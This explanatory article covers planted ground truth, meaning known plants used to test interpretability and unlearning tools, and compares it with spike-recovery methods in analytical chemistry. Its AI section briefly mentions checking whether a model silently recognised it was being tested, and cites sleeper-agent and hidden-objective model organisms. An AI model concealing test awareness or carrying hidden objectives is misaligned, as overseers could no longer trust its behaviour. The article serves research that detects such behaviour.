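# Planted ground truth as a test of interpretability and unlearning tools

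## What is planted ground truth, and what can it prove?

Planted ground truth is a fact, behaviour, feature or mechanism that researchers deliberately put into an AI model so that they know the right answer to a test before they run it. They use it to check interpretability tools, which are meant to explain what goes on inside a model, and unlearning tools, which are meant to remove something a model has learned. Both are hard to check on an ordinary model because nobody knows everything it contains. If researchers put in an item themselves, called a plant, they know at least one thing the model contains. Chemists do something similar when they add a known amount of a substance to a sample and check how much of it their instrument detects.

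### Models, and the tools that explain or edit them

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It consists of layers of simple units, often called neurons, joined by connections whose numerical strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training procedure adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the patterns the network detects emerge from this process. Programmers do not choose the weights. When a trained model processes text, its units compute numbers called activations, which change with each input while the weights stay fixed.

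In pretraining, developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which gives it broad knowledge. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of chosen data. Researchers often insert a plant through fine-tuning because it takes less compute, but much of what they want to understand about a model comes from pretraining.

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network does what it does. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that researchers understand a network's decisions when they know its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. The usual method is to split the network into parts, guess what each part does and then test the guess. A probe is a small classifier used to detect a concept from the network's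 activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers then try to label the features. Both are white-box tools, which use the network's internals, whereas black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

The guesses can easily be wrong, because a network's solution to a problem may look nothing like a person's. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, where a person might use simple carries, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

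Unlearning has a sharper definition, at least on paper. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, start from a training set D and a forget set F, the part of D whose influence should go. What remains is the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the retain model, and it is the standard for perfect unlearning. Training involves chance, so the definition compares distributions of models. Write L(U) for the distribution that the unlearning procedure produces and L(M) for the distribution of retain models. Exact unlearning requires

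L(U) = L(M),

and approximate unlearning requires

Dist(L(U), L(M)) ≤ τ,

for some chosen measure of distance, Dist, and some tolerance τ. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the word for this. Teaching a model to refuse questions about bomb-making is a different goal in their view, since no precise set of training documents defines it. Most of the field speaks more loosely. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe the aim as removing a target's influence while preserving other capabilities, and they find that the choice of target and of tests affects the results that researchers report.

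### Tools without an answer key

People most want these tools where nothing else can check the results. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe that Anthropic applied interpretability tools to questions with no known ground truth, such as whether a model had recognised that it was being tested without saying so. These examples come from the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, the documents in which Anthropic describes each model and its safety tests. Most of the examples include caveats about how far to trust the tool, which seem unavoidable.

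A plausible explanation of a network still needs to be checked. Sharkey and colleagues list several "interpretability illusions", convincing explanations that later turned out to be false, and complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example. A model translates English into Spanish, and in its training data every doctor is male and every male person is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model picks the masculine article. The neuron might respond to doctors, in which case the model is arguably biased, or to men, in which case it is only applying grammar. Both readings fit every training example. Lee and colleagues therefore ask that interpretability claims be falsifiable, meaning that a targeted test could in principle prove them wrong.

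For unlearning, the ground truth is in principle a model retrained without the deleted data, but such a model is usually out of reach. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Evaluators often check only whether the model still gives the unwanted answer. Yoon and colleagues explain that this can mislead, because a model that refuses every question gets an excellent score, even though a model retrained without the data might well have given a partly correct answer. Paraphrased questions or a little further training also often bring the supposedly deleted content back.

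Planting the ground truth avoids both difficulties. Researchers who trained a model to follow a certain rule can compare a tool's explanation of the model with that rule. If they added the forget set in a short fine-tuning run, they can make the retain model with another short run that leaves it out.

### The microprocessor study

An influential argument for testing methods on known material came from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Engineers had designed the whole chip, so all of it was ground truth even though nothing had been planted in it. An earlier project had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and wire. Three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and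 Pitfall, stood in for an animal's behaviours.

Electrical engineers know what a good description of such a chip looks like. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes the numbers in its registers (small stores for data) or exchanges data with the outside. Its arithmetic unit does calculations using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether standard neuroscience analyses would produce anything close to this description.

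Jonas and Kording began their causal tests by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time, as an experimenter might damage small areas of a brain, and checking whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,565 transistors it made no difference. Another 1,560 were necessary for all three games, and 186 were necessary for exactly one. They say it would be "grossly misleading" for a neuroscientist to conclude from the last figure that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, because the transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and one that matters for only one of these games could also matter for a game that wasn't tested.

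The other analyses also produced things that looked like findings:

- Some transistors switched at rates closely tied to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. None of the five that Jonas and Kording display had any direct role in setting that brightness.
- Average activity over patches of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. They were by-products of the computation.
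- Granger causality, a statistical method that asks whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, got some of the connections right. It showed that the registers affect the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator on the registers, which is just as real.
- A technique that compresses the activity of all the transistors into six components picked up the chip's clock and its signal for switching between reading and writing. Both exist, and neither says much about how the chip processes information.

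Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more would not have helped. They lacked any method for getting from the data to the hierarchy of functions. If they had been studying a brain, nobody could have noticed that this method was missing.

The study annoyed some neuroscientists. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, published in 2016 after a first version of the study had appeared, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Unlike the chip, brains respond variably, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. Sejnowski saw no reason why methods for one should work for the other. Jonas and Kording had anticipated this objection and answered that many of the differences make the chip easier to study, because it is deterministic, has a single type of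 transistor, and allows any experiment. This is a good answer for most of the analyses, but a weaker one for the pixel-brightness result because, as they concede, such analyses are arguably better justified in brains, whose areas are more strongly modular.

In a follow-up, *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) applied the lesion test to a tiny neural network evolved to play Space Invaders. It played poorly but better than chance, averaging 337 points against 148 for random play. Silencing a unit called neuron 0, along with all eleven of its connections, had little effect on the score, yet cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single cut. Fakhar and Hilgetag then knocked out many combinations of units and averaged each unit's contribution across them, a measure known in game theory as the Shapley value. By this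 measure, neuron 0 was the most influential unit in the network. Lesioning units one at a time had missed this, so single lesions can mislead in neural networks as well as in microprocessors. The evidence is less conclusive than the microprocessor's, though, because an evolved network has no blueprint against which to check the Shapley ranking.

### Calibration and falsification

One way researchers use plants is for calibration, which estimates how often a tool finds what is there and how often its reports are correct. This requires many plants, as well as blanks (comparable models or samples with nothing planted in them) to count false alarms.

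*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) is a clear example of the procedure, although it plants ground truth in models' answers rather than in the models. It deals with audits in which auditors question language models on behalf of many personas and look for interactions, which are combinations of attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation, whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. When a statistical method flags an interaction in real answers, nobody can tell whether the flag is right. The benchmark therefore takes real answers from three models, keeps their structure, and shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. The tester can then compute recall, the share of planted interactions that a method flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct. In data sets with no planted interaction, every flag is a false positive, though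 rounding answers to a survey scale complicates this.

Falsification shows that a tool fails where it ought to succeed. If someone claims that a tool reveals what drives a model's decisions, a single model with a known and simple decision rule can refute the claim if the tool fails to find that rule. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark partly for this purpose. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no according to hidden decision trees, each of which used between one and four of ten input fields. They admit that this gives up some realism, but argue that negative results are still informative because a method that struggles in such a favourable, simplified setting is unlikely to solve the harder problem of auditing a real model. Jonas and Kording had made the same argument about the chip.

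A calibration figure such as "the tool finds 80% of plants" describes the plants in that test and others like them. A single miss refutes only the claim that the tool is reliable. To test the claim that it often helps, a tester needs a success rate, which calibration provides.

### Why failure counts for more than success

Failure on an easy plant is strong evidence against a tool, but success is only weak evidence that the tool can handle hard natural cases. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tool has a 50% chance of being good, meaning that it can handle those cases, and is otherwise weak. Good tools find the easy plant 95% of the time, and weak tools find it 80% of the time. If the tool finds the plant, the probability that it is good rises from 50% to about 54%. If it misses the plant, the probability falls to 20%.

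With a hard plant, a hit is stronger evidence than a miss. Suppose good tools find the plant 60% of the time and weak tools 5%. A hit then raises the probability that the tool is good to about 92%, while a miss lowers it only to about 30%. A miss is therefore the stronger evidence only when the plant is easy, and people can dispute whether a plant is easy for a given tool.

Inferring anything from a tool's failure requires two assumptions. The first is that the plant is at least as easy for the tool as the natural cases that matter. Sejnowski denied this about the chip. The second is that the plant is really there, in a form the tool could detect. Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of validation examples, which shows that the models had learned the behaviour. They do not claim that the models store the rule internally as a decision tree, so a tool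 that looked for an explicit tree and found none would not have failed.

Inferring from success takes a stronger assumption, called representativeness, which is that the plant resembles the natural thing in whatever respects the tool relies on. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes conditions for representativeness in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known unusual property. The model must reliably show the planted behaviour, and it must keep the general abilities of the model it came from, because a damaged model is weak evidence of how capable, naturally trained models behave. The paper also measures whether the model's activations remain natural, which matters for any tool that reads activations. Earlier projects such as *Sleeper Agents* and *Auditing Hidden Objectives* reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but not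 whether the activations remained natural.

Success also has to come from the tool. If a model will state its hidden rule when asked, an auditor who finds the rule using a white-box tool has not shown that the tool helped. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder, and they derive a limit on what a tool can add. The limit depends on I, the information that the tool's output carries about the model's answer to a new input, beyond what the input, the earlier questions and answers, and the model's own explanation already give. The best achievable gain in accuracy is at most √(I/2). When I is zero, the tool contributes nothing, even if the audit succeeds.

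It is hard to satisfy all of these assumptions with one plant. If researchers force a particular mechanism into a network, they know what is there, but ordinary training might never produce anything like it. Training the network realistically reduces that concern but leaves them unsure what it learned.

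## How do laboratories use spikes to measure recovery and matrix effects?

Analytical chemists routinely add a known amount of the substance they are measuring, such as a pesticide in spinach or a drug in blood, to some of their samples. They call the added amount a spike, the measured substance the analyte, and everything else in the sample the matrix.

### The recovery formula

Laboratories use spikes mainly because they usually lose some of the analyte before they can measure it. To measure a trace of something in food or blood, a laboratory first has to move it into a much simpler solution. *Harmonised guidelines for the use of recovery information in analytical measurement* (Thompson, Ellison and colleagues, 1999), written for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), explains that a substantial share often stays behind in the matrix, which makes the result too low.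 The result alone doesn't show how much was lost. A second method without any losses would show this, but laboratories rarely have one. They can sometimes buy a reference material with a certified content, but few of these exist, and manufacturers have to dry and powder the food ones, which may change how readily the analyte comes out. A spike is a cheaper way to estimate the loss.

If the laboratory has a blank, meaning a specimen of the matrix with effectively no analyte in it, it can spike that. Otherwise it splits an ordinary sample and spikes one of the portions. Write Q(O) for the amount the method finds in the original sample, Q(O+S) for the amount it finds in the spiked one, and Q(S) for the amount added. Thorburn Burns, Danzer and Townshend (2002), in *Use of the terms "recovery" and "apparent recovery" in analytical procedures*, give the recovery as

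R = [Q(O+S) − Q(O)] / Q(S).

Suppose a laboratory finds 30 nanograms of a pesticide in one half of a sample. It adds 50 nanograms to the other half and finds 70. The method detected 40 of the 50 added nanograms, so the recovery is 80%. If the pesticide already in the sample suffers the same loss, each half held 30/0.8 = 37.5 nanograms. That assumption is doubtful, because a fresh spike may separate from the matrix more easily than the pesticide that was already there.

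A spike also tests only the steps that come after it, as Thorburn Burns and colleagues point out. If the laboratory adds it at the bench, the recovery doesn't reflect anything the sample lost before then. Because the formula subtracts the unspiked result from the spiked one, any constant error cancels out. A method that always reads 10 nanograms too high would have found 40 and 80 in the example, and the recovery would still be 80%.

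Chemists have used the word "recovery" in two senses. To keep them apart, Thorburn Burns and colleagues reserve "recovery" for the yield of an extraction and use "apparent recovery" for a concentration read off a calibration graph divided by the true value. A laboratory draws this graph by measuring several standards (samples of known concentration) and plotting signal against concentration. If the standards and the real samples both lose 40% of their analyte, the losses cancel, and the apparent recovery is 100% although the yield is only 60%. A procedure that loses analyte can therefore still give accurate results, provided the standards and the samples lose the same proportion.

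### Separating extraction losses from matrix effects

Recovery may be low because some of the analyte was lost during extraction, or because it reached the instrument but was not detected. The second problem can occur in liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which many laboratories use to measure drugs and contaminants. An extract of the sample flows through a column, which different substances leave at different times. The instrument sprays the outflow as fine charged droplets, then sorts the ions (charged molecules) that form by mass and measures them. *Mitigating Matrix Effects in LC–ESI–MS/MS Analysis* (Bowman, Ejzak and colleagues, 2023) explains that other substances leaving the column at the same time as the analyte can compete with it for charge or change how the droplets form.

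This second problem is a matrix effect. *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), the main international guideline for drug laboratories, uses the term for any change in the analyte's signal caused by interfering and often unidentified components of the sample. The guideline, usually known as M10, comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets technical requirements for medicines. Chemists call a drop in the signal "suppression" and a rise "enhancement".

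Matuszewski and colleagues described a design in 2003 that separates the two causes. The laboratory prepares three sets of samples with the same amount of analyte:

- A: the analyte in pure solvent.
- B: a blank sample that the laboratory extracts first and spikes afterwards.
- C: a blank sample that the laboratory spikes first and extracts afterwards.

Let q be the amount of analyte and k the signal per unit of analyte in pure solvent. Let m be the factor by which the matrix changes the signal, and r the share of the analyte that survives extraction. Then

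A = kq, B = kmq, C = kmrq,

and dividing one signal by another isolates each factor:

matrix effect = B/A = m
extraction recovery = C/B = r
process efficiency = C/A = mr.

B and C both contain the matrix, so its effect on the signal cancels in C/B, which measures recovery. No analyte in A or B has gone through the extraction, so B/A measures the matrix effect alone. Process efficiency is the product of these two ratios, C/A.

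Suppose the signals are A = 1000, B = 700 and C = 560. The matrix effect is then 70%, so the matrix suppresses 30% of the signal. The extraction recovery is 560/700 = 80%, and the process efficiency is 56%. An analyst who measured only A and C would get the 56% but could not tell how much of the loss came from the matrix and how much from extraction. The first three rows below all have the same process efficiency.

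| Case | A | B | C | Matrix effect | Extraction recovery | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 1000 | 700 | 560 | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Poor extraction only | 1000 | 1000 | 560 | 100% | 56% | 56% |
| Suppression only | 1000 | 560 | 560 | 56% | 100% | 56% |
| Errors that cancel | 1000 | 1250 | 1000 | 125% | 80% | 100% |

A laboratory with poor extraction might try another solvent, but that would not help one whose only problem is suppression. The last row is the most misleading, because the overall figure looks perfect but would no longer look that way in a sample without the enhancement.

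Jung, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Determination of ETN101, a novel anti-hepatic cancer agent and its two metabolites*, ran the three-set design on rat plasma, liver, urine and faeces, using six individual lots of each. For ETN101, the matrix effect ranged from 47% to 160%, the extraction recovery from 57% to 93%, and the process efficiency from 32% to 102%. Suppression was worst in liver, while faeces enhanced the signal. Since extraction recovery never exceeded 93%, a process efficiency of 102% must include signal enhancement of at least about 10%, which made up for analyte lost in extraction.

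The algebra assumes that m is the same at every concentration, which is not always true, according to the University of Tartu's course page *Quantitative estimation of matrix effect, recovery and process efficiency*. Suppression can also differ between varieties of the same fruit, and it may vary so much from day to day that a laboratory cannot use one measurement of it to correct later results.

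The meanings of the letters also vary between papers, so they are worth checking. *Quantitation of paracetamol by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry in human plasma* uses A, B and C as above, but *Therapeutic Drug Monitoring of Everolimus Using Volumetric Absorptive Microsampling* swaps B and C.

### Correcting for the matrix

Laboratories can reduce matrix effects by removing the interfering substances, through a cleaner extraction or a better separation on the column. Diluting the sample also helps, as long as the instrument can still measure the analyte. When some matrix effect remains, laboratories can correct for it in several ways.

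If A = 1000 in the worked example was the signal for 100 nanograms per millilitre, pure solvent gives 10 units of signal per nanogram per millilitre, and a real sample that has gone through the whole procedure gives 5.6. A real sample containing 50 nanograms per millilitre would therefore produce a signal of 280. A laboratory that calibrated with standards in pure solvent would report this as 28 instead of 50.

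In **matrix-matched calibration**, the laboratory makes its standards by spiking blank matrix and takes them through the same procedure as the samples. The calibration line now has a slope of 5.6, so a signal of 280 correctly reads as 50. ICH calls for calibration standards in the same biological matrix as the study samples. The weakness is that urine varies from person to person. If the next sample also contains 50 but keeps only 50% of its signal instead of 70%, it will produce a signal of 200, and the laboratory will report about 36.

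In standard addition, the laboratory uses each sample for its own calibration. It divides the sample into equal portions, leaves one alone and spikes the others with different known amounts. In the example, additions of 0, 50 and 100 give signals of 280, 560 and 840. The line through these points reaches zero at −50, so the sample contained 50. With the more strongly suppressed sample, the signals are 200, 400 and 600, and the line again reaches zero at −50. The correction no longer depends on the strength of the suppression. But the method works only if the signal rises in a straight line with concentration, and it multiplies the number of measurements, which is a serious drawback for a laboratory with hundreds of samples.

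**Internal standards.** The laboratory adds the same known amount of a second, related substance to every standard and every sample, and works with the ratio of the two signals. Ideally this substance is the analyte itself with some of its atoms replaced by heavier isotopes. The instrument can tell the two apart by mass, while in other respects they should behave alike. If the same k, m and r apply to both, the ratio of the signals is

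kmrq / kmrq′ = q/q′,

where q′ is the known amount of the labelled substance. The losses and the suppression cancel within each sample, however much they vary between samples. This is why ICH recommends an isotope-labelled standard whenever possible for methods that use mass spectrometry.

The choice of isotope label affects how well an internal standard corrects for matrix effects. Bowman and colleagues found this when measuring exposure to xylenes, a family of industrial solvents, from urine. They spiked 14 people's urine at three levels with 2-methylhippuric acid, which the body makes from one of the xylenes. With an internal standard labelled with carbon-13, the results were on average 3.5% too low, well within the usual tolerance of 15%. With one labelled with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, they were on average 38.4% too low, and the error in individual urines ranged from 12.6%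 to 59.2%. The deuterium-labelled standard left the column about 1.8 seconds before the analyte, so it entered the spray alongside different substances from the urine, which suppressed its signal by a different amount.

For a closely related compound, 4-methylhippuric acid, the deuterium standard also came out about 1.8 seconds early, yet the average error was under 1%. So the time shift did no harm where suppression was about the same at both times. A spike showed this, which an analyst could hardly have predicted from the chemistry of the label.

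Bowman and colleagues think matrix-matched calibration would not have corrected the bias seen with the deuterium standard. They consider a laboratory that calibrates in a urine with the average bias, and by subtracting percentages they calculate errors of 25.8% for the least affected urine and 20.8% for the most affected. The actual errors would be larger, because calibration divides one response by another. The ratios are 0.874/0.616, or about 1.42, and 0.408/0.616, or about 0.66, so the laboratory would report 42% too much for the least affected urine and 34% too little for the most affected.

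Isotope-labelled substances can be expensive or unavailable, so many laboratories use a different compound with similar chemistry instead. Thompson and colleagues consider this technically inferior to spiking with the analyte itself and say it can bias results in either direction. Jung and colleagues had this kind of problem with amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug they used as their internal standard in plasma. In preliminary runs on tissue, its signal rose gradually from one injection to the next, so they used another drug, glipizide, for the tissues.

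### When the sample already contains the substance

The three-set design is easiest with a blank, but many substances have no natural blank. For example, human serum normally contains some cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system. An antibody assay often cannot distinguish cytokine molecules added by the laboratory from those made by the donor's body.

The laboratory then has to allow for the natural amount, and the result depends heavily on how it does so. Suppose a serum contains 40 picograms of a cytokine per millilitre, the laboratory adds 5 more, and the assay then measures 42. Subtracting the natural amount first, as in the recovery formula, gives (42 − 40)/5 = 40%. Dividing the measurement by the expected total gives 42/45 = 93%, which looks like a pass but mostly reflects cytokine that was there from the start. If the assay had missed the spike entirely and measured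 40, the second calculation would still have given 89%. ICH rightly recommends subtraction, because a method can pass the second calculation without detecting the spike.

Subtracting one reading from the other combines the errors of both. Suppose each reading in the example has a standard deviation of 10%. The difference then has a standard deviation of about 6 picograms, more than the 5 the laboratory added, so the calculated recovery could easily fall below zero or above 200%. With a spike of 40 picograms, the standard deviation falls to about 22% of the amount added, and with a spike of 120, to about 14%.

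For this reason, Thompson and colleagues advise making the spike at least as large as the natural amount when that amount is appreciable. ICH asks for a spike large enough to make the concentration three-fold higher than the natural one, or at least statistically different from it. A larger spike gives more certainty, but it tests the method at a higher concentration than the one the laboratory may care about, and recovery can change with concentration.

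ICH also lets a laboratory calibrate in a surrogate matrix, such as a buffer, a serum stripped of the substance, or the serum of another species. Alternatively, the laboratory can keep the real matrix and calibrate with an isotope-labelled version of the analyte, which the instrument can distinguish from the natural one. In both cases, it has to check that recovery and matrix effects are the same for the substitute as for the original matrix or analyte. These provisions apply to drugs that also occur naturally in the body, as in replacement therapies. Biomarkers are outside the guideline's scope, so a laboratory that measures cytokines as signs of disease cannot simply adopt M10's rules.

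### What the validation rules require

Before regulators rely on a method, the laboratory has to validate it, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline M10 on bioanalytical method validation and study sample analysis* (2022) brought the ICH text into effect in the EU on 21 January 2023. For chromatographic methods, the main requirements that involve spikes and blanks are these:

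| Test | Samples | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interference | Blanks from at least 6 sources | Signal no more than 20% of the analyte's signal at the lowest calibrated concentration |
| Calibration | A blank, a blank with internal standard only, and standards at 6 or more concentrations | At least 75% of standards within 15% of the true value (20% at the lowest concentration) |
| Accuracy and precision | At least 4 concentrations, 5 replicates per run, and 3 runs over 2 or more days | Within 15% of the true value, with a coefficient of variation of 15% or less (20% for both at the lowest concentration) |
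| Matrix effect | A low and a high concentration, at least 3 replicates of each, in matrix from at least 6 sources | The same 15% limits, separately for every source |
| Extraction recovery | Typically 3 concentrations | No fixed percentage, but the recovery must be consistent |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. ICH allows fewer sources for matrices that are hard to obtain, such as cerebrospinal fluid. It also says laboratories should make calibration standards and test samples from separate stock solutions, unless they have verified the accuracy and stability of a shared one. A mistake in an unverified shared stock would affect both equally, so the test would not detect it.

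Testing several concentrations guards against two problems. First, recovery can vary with concentration. Thompson and colleagues describe an analyte that sticks to a limited number of sites on the matrix or the glassware. At very low concentrations nearly all of it sticks and recovery is close to zero, whereas at high concentrations the sites are full and almost all of it is recovered. Second, two errors can cancel at one concentration. If a method adds 10 units to every reading and detects only 90% of the analyte, it gives 100 when the true value is 100, but 55 when it is 50 and 190 when it is 200. This is why Thorburn Burns and colleagues warn that a single apparent recovery of 100% does not validate a method.

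The 15% limit for matrix effects applies to the concentration the laboratory reports after calibration and correction with the internal standard, not to the raw ratio B/A. *Rapid Quantification of Ceftobiprole in Human Plasma and Cerebrospinal Fluid by LC-MS/MS* reports matrix effects of 97% to 106% for the antibiotic, so there was little to correct. Jung and colleagues found a much wider range for ETN101, from 47% to 160%, but within each type of matrix the effect varied by no more than 15% between lots, and they calibrated with standards in matching matrix. Their results for the drug in plasma were 87% to 116% of the true value. These are within the limits because the highest figure occurred at the lowest concentration, where ICH allows an error of 20%.

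The IUPAC guidelines are broader than M10, covering food and environmental analysis too, and they leave more to judgement. Thompson and colleagues suggest that a laboratory probably needs at least ten diverse matrices to estimate recovery, and they treat the variation in recovery across these matrices as the main part of the uncertainty. For routine work, they recommend control charts rather than a fixed percentage. The laboratory establishes the normal range of recoveries during validation, plots the recovery from each later run, and investigates any run outside the range.

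They also take a side in an old dispute, over whether a laboratory should correct its results for recovery at all. If it measures 40 and knows that its recovery is 80%, it could report 40 or 50, and with a legal limit of 45 the choice decides whether the sample passes. Thompson and colleagues recommend correction unless there is an overriding reason against it, such as a legal limit that regulators set using uncorrected data. The correction brings in an uncertainty of its own. If x is the result and R the recovery, with standard uncertainties u(x) and u(R), the relative uncertainty of the corrected result is

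√[(u(x)/x)² + (u(R)/R)²].

Uncertainties of 3% in the measurement and 10% in the recovery combine to about 10.4%. The uncorrected result looks more precise at 3%, but only because that figure leaves out a known bias of 20%. The argument for correction seems sound, but AOAC International, one of the bodies behind the guidelines, did not accept correction as a general policy, though it accepted the guidelines' scientific principles. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, published a version that omits the advice to correct but still requires laboratories to state whether they corrected their results and by how much.

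ICH M10 also requires laboratories to measure some of the real study samples a second time, because these can contain things that spiked samples lack, such as compounds the body has made from the drug.

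## When does a spike behave differently from the natural substance?

A spike misleads when it differs from the natural substance in something that affects the measurement, such as how tightly it clings to the sample. The chemists Vicki Barwick and Stephen Ellison allowed for this in 1999 by dividing recovery into three factors:

R = R(m) × R(s) × R(rep).

R(m) is the method's own recovery, which a laboratory usually estimates by spiking a typical material. R(s) adjusts for the particular sample, since a soil rich in clay may retain more of the substance than the soil used for validation. R(rep) adjusts for how well the spike represents the substance that was already there, and equals 1 if the two behave alike. Anyone who plants a behaviour in an AI model also has to consider how well it represents the behaviours that were already there.

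Suppose a soil contains 100 nanograms of an old pesticide and the method extracts only 60. The laboratory adds 100 nanograms of fresh pesticide to a second portion and finds 155. The usual formula subtracts the unspiked result, so the spike recovery is (155 − 60)/100 = 95%, but the recovery of the pesticide already in the soil is 60%. If the laboratory corrects its result with the spike recovery, it reports 60/0.95, or about 63 nanograms, instead of the true 100. Here R(m) is 0.95, R(s) is 1 and R(rep) is 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. More spikes would make the 95% figure more precise but would not bring it closer to 60%.

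### Residues that have aged in soil

Pesticides can stay in soil for decades before anyone measures them. According to *Soil Pollution and Its Interrelation with Interfacial Chemistry*, a contaminant may diffuse into tiny pores within days or weeks, bond more strongly with organic matter over months or years, and become enclosed in minerals over decades. Solvents then extract less of it, and living things absorb less of it, than they would of a fresh spike, which hasn't had time to undergo these changes.

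Tang and colleagues found that earthworms took up considerably less DDT from soil where it had aged for 49 years than from soil with freshly added DDT. *Development of simplified probabilistic models for predicting phytoextraction timeframes of soil contaminants*, a study of a polluted tree nursery in Sweden, cites this work. The experiments show that aged and fresh DDT are not interchangeable, but they don't give a value for R(rep), because a strong solvent may extract DDT that a worm cannot absorb.

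How a substance is added to soil also affects its availability. *Comparison of the bioavailability of benzo[a]pyrene (B[a]P) in a B[a]P-contaminated soil* compared single and repeated additions of benzo[a]pyrene, a pollutant formed when fuel burns incompletely. Its availability fell rapidly with time in the soil, and at every stage it was lower after repeated additions than after a single one. The soil was sterile and the containers were closed, so the researchers could rule out microbes and evaporation. They think ageing probably explains the difference.

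Regulators can correct for ageing if they know the size of its effect. Most of the copper toxicity data used in *Derivation of Soil Ecological Criteria for Copper in Chinese Soils* came from laboratory tests run two weeks after the soil was spiked with a soluble copper salt. Copper becomes less toxic the longer it stays in soil, so the study applies an ageing factor to these data. The factor is based on measurements of spiked soils left outdoors for up to two years. In those soils, time and acidity were the best predictors of how much copper remained available.

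### Samples from dosed patients

In drug trials, laboratories validate a method on spiked blank plasma and then use it on blood from people who have taken the drug. ICH lists several reasons the results may differ. The drug may bind to proteins differently, and patients may be taking other medicines or have substances in their blood that the blank lacks. Some metabolites, the compounds the body makes from a drug, can also turn back into the drug and raise the measured concentration.

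*Development and Validation of a Novel LC-MS/MS Method for a TDM-Guided Personalization* reports a difference of this kind in a test for busulfan, a drug that children receive before a stem cell transplant. The researchers measured spiked controls and patients' samples three times in each of three sessions. The controls varied by less than 15%, which was acceptable, but the patients' samples varied by 10% to 40%. The researchers had been mixing each plasma sample with three times its volume of acetonitrile, a solvent that removes proteins. When they tried two protocols with more solvent, the variation in patients' samples fell to 10% with one and 4% with the other. If they had tested only spiked plasma, they would have kept the original method.

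ICH's safeguard, the second measurement of real study samples, is called incurred sample reanalysis, where "incurred" means that the drug entered the sample through dosing. The laboratory uses the same method in a separate run on another day. It must repeat at least 10% of the first 1,000 samples and 5% of the rest, so a trial with 3,000 samples needs 200 repeats. ICH recommends choosing samples from around the peak concentration and from the later period when the body is eliminating the drug. For each sample, the laboratory calculates

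% difference = (repeat − initial) / mean of the two × 100.

For chromatographic methods, at least two-thirds of the repeats must differ from the original reading by no more than 20% of the mean of the two. Readings of 50 and 60 differ by 10/55, or about 18%, so they pass. The limit is 30% for ligand-binding assays, such as those that use antibodies.

This rule can detect a metabolite that keeps turning back into the drug during storage, provided enough of it changes between the two runs. It would not detect one that changes to the same extent during each extraction, or any other constant bias. If a method detects 60% of the drug in a patient's sample both times, the difference is zero. The rule also allows a third of the repeats to differ by any amount. Laboratories need not investigate a single sample that differs by more than 50%, although ICH advises them to look into patterns, such as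 a patient whose samples all fail.

### Synthetic RNA in single cells

Biologists have a similar problem with RNA, the molecule into which cells copy their active genes. In RNA sequencing, a laboratory converts RNA into DNA, copies the DNA many times and reads fragments of it. The number of fragments read from a gene depends on how much of its RNA the cell contained, how much the procedure captured and how many fragments the sequencer read in total. In spike-in normalisation, the laboratory adds the same amount of a known RNA, the spike, to every sample, then scales each sample's counts so that the spike's count is the same in all of them.

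The best-known spikes are 92 artificial RNA molecules, or transcripts, designed by the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC). Quinn, Erb and colleagues (2019), in *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data*, describe them as 250 to 2,000 letters long, with abundances that span a million-fold range. Like most natural messenger RNAs, each ends in a run of adenines, one of the four RNA letters, so the same chemistry can capture both. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* explains that the transcripts fall into four groups of 23, which the consortium combined into two mixtures. The groups differ in abundance between the mixtures by ratios of 4:1, 1:1, 1:1.5 and 1:2. A laboratory that adds one mixture to healthy tissue and the other to diseased tissue therefore knows which differences to expect among the spikes.

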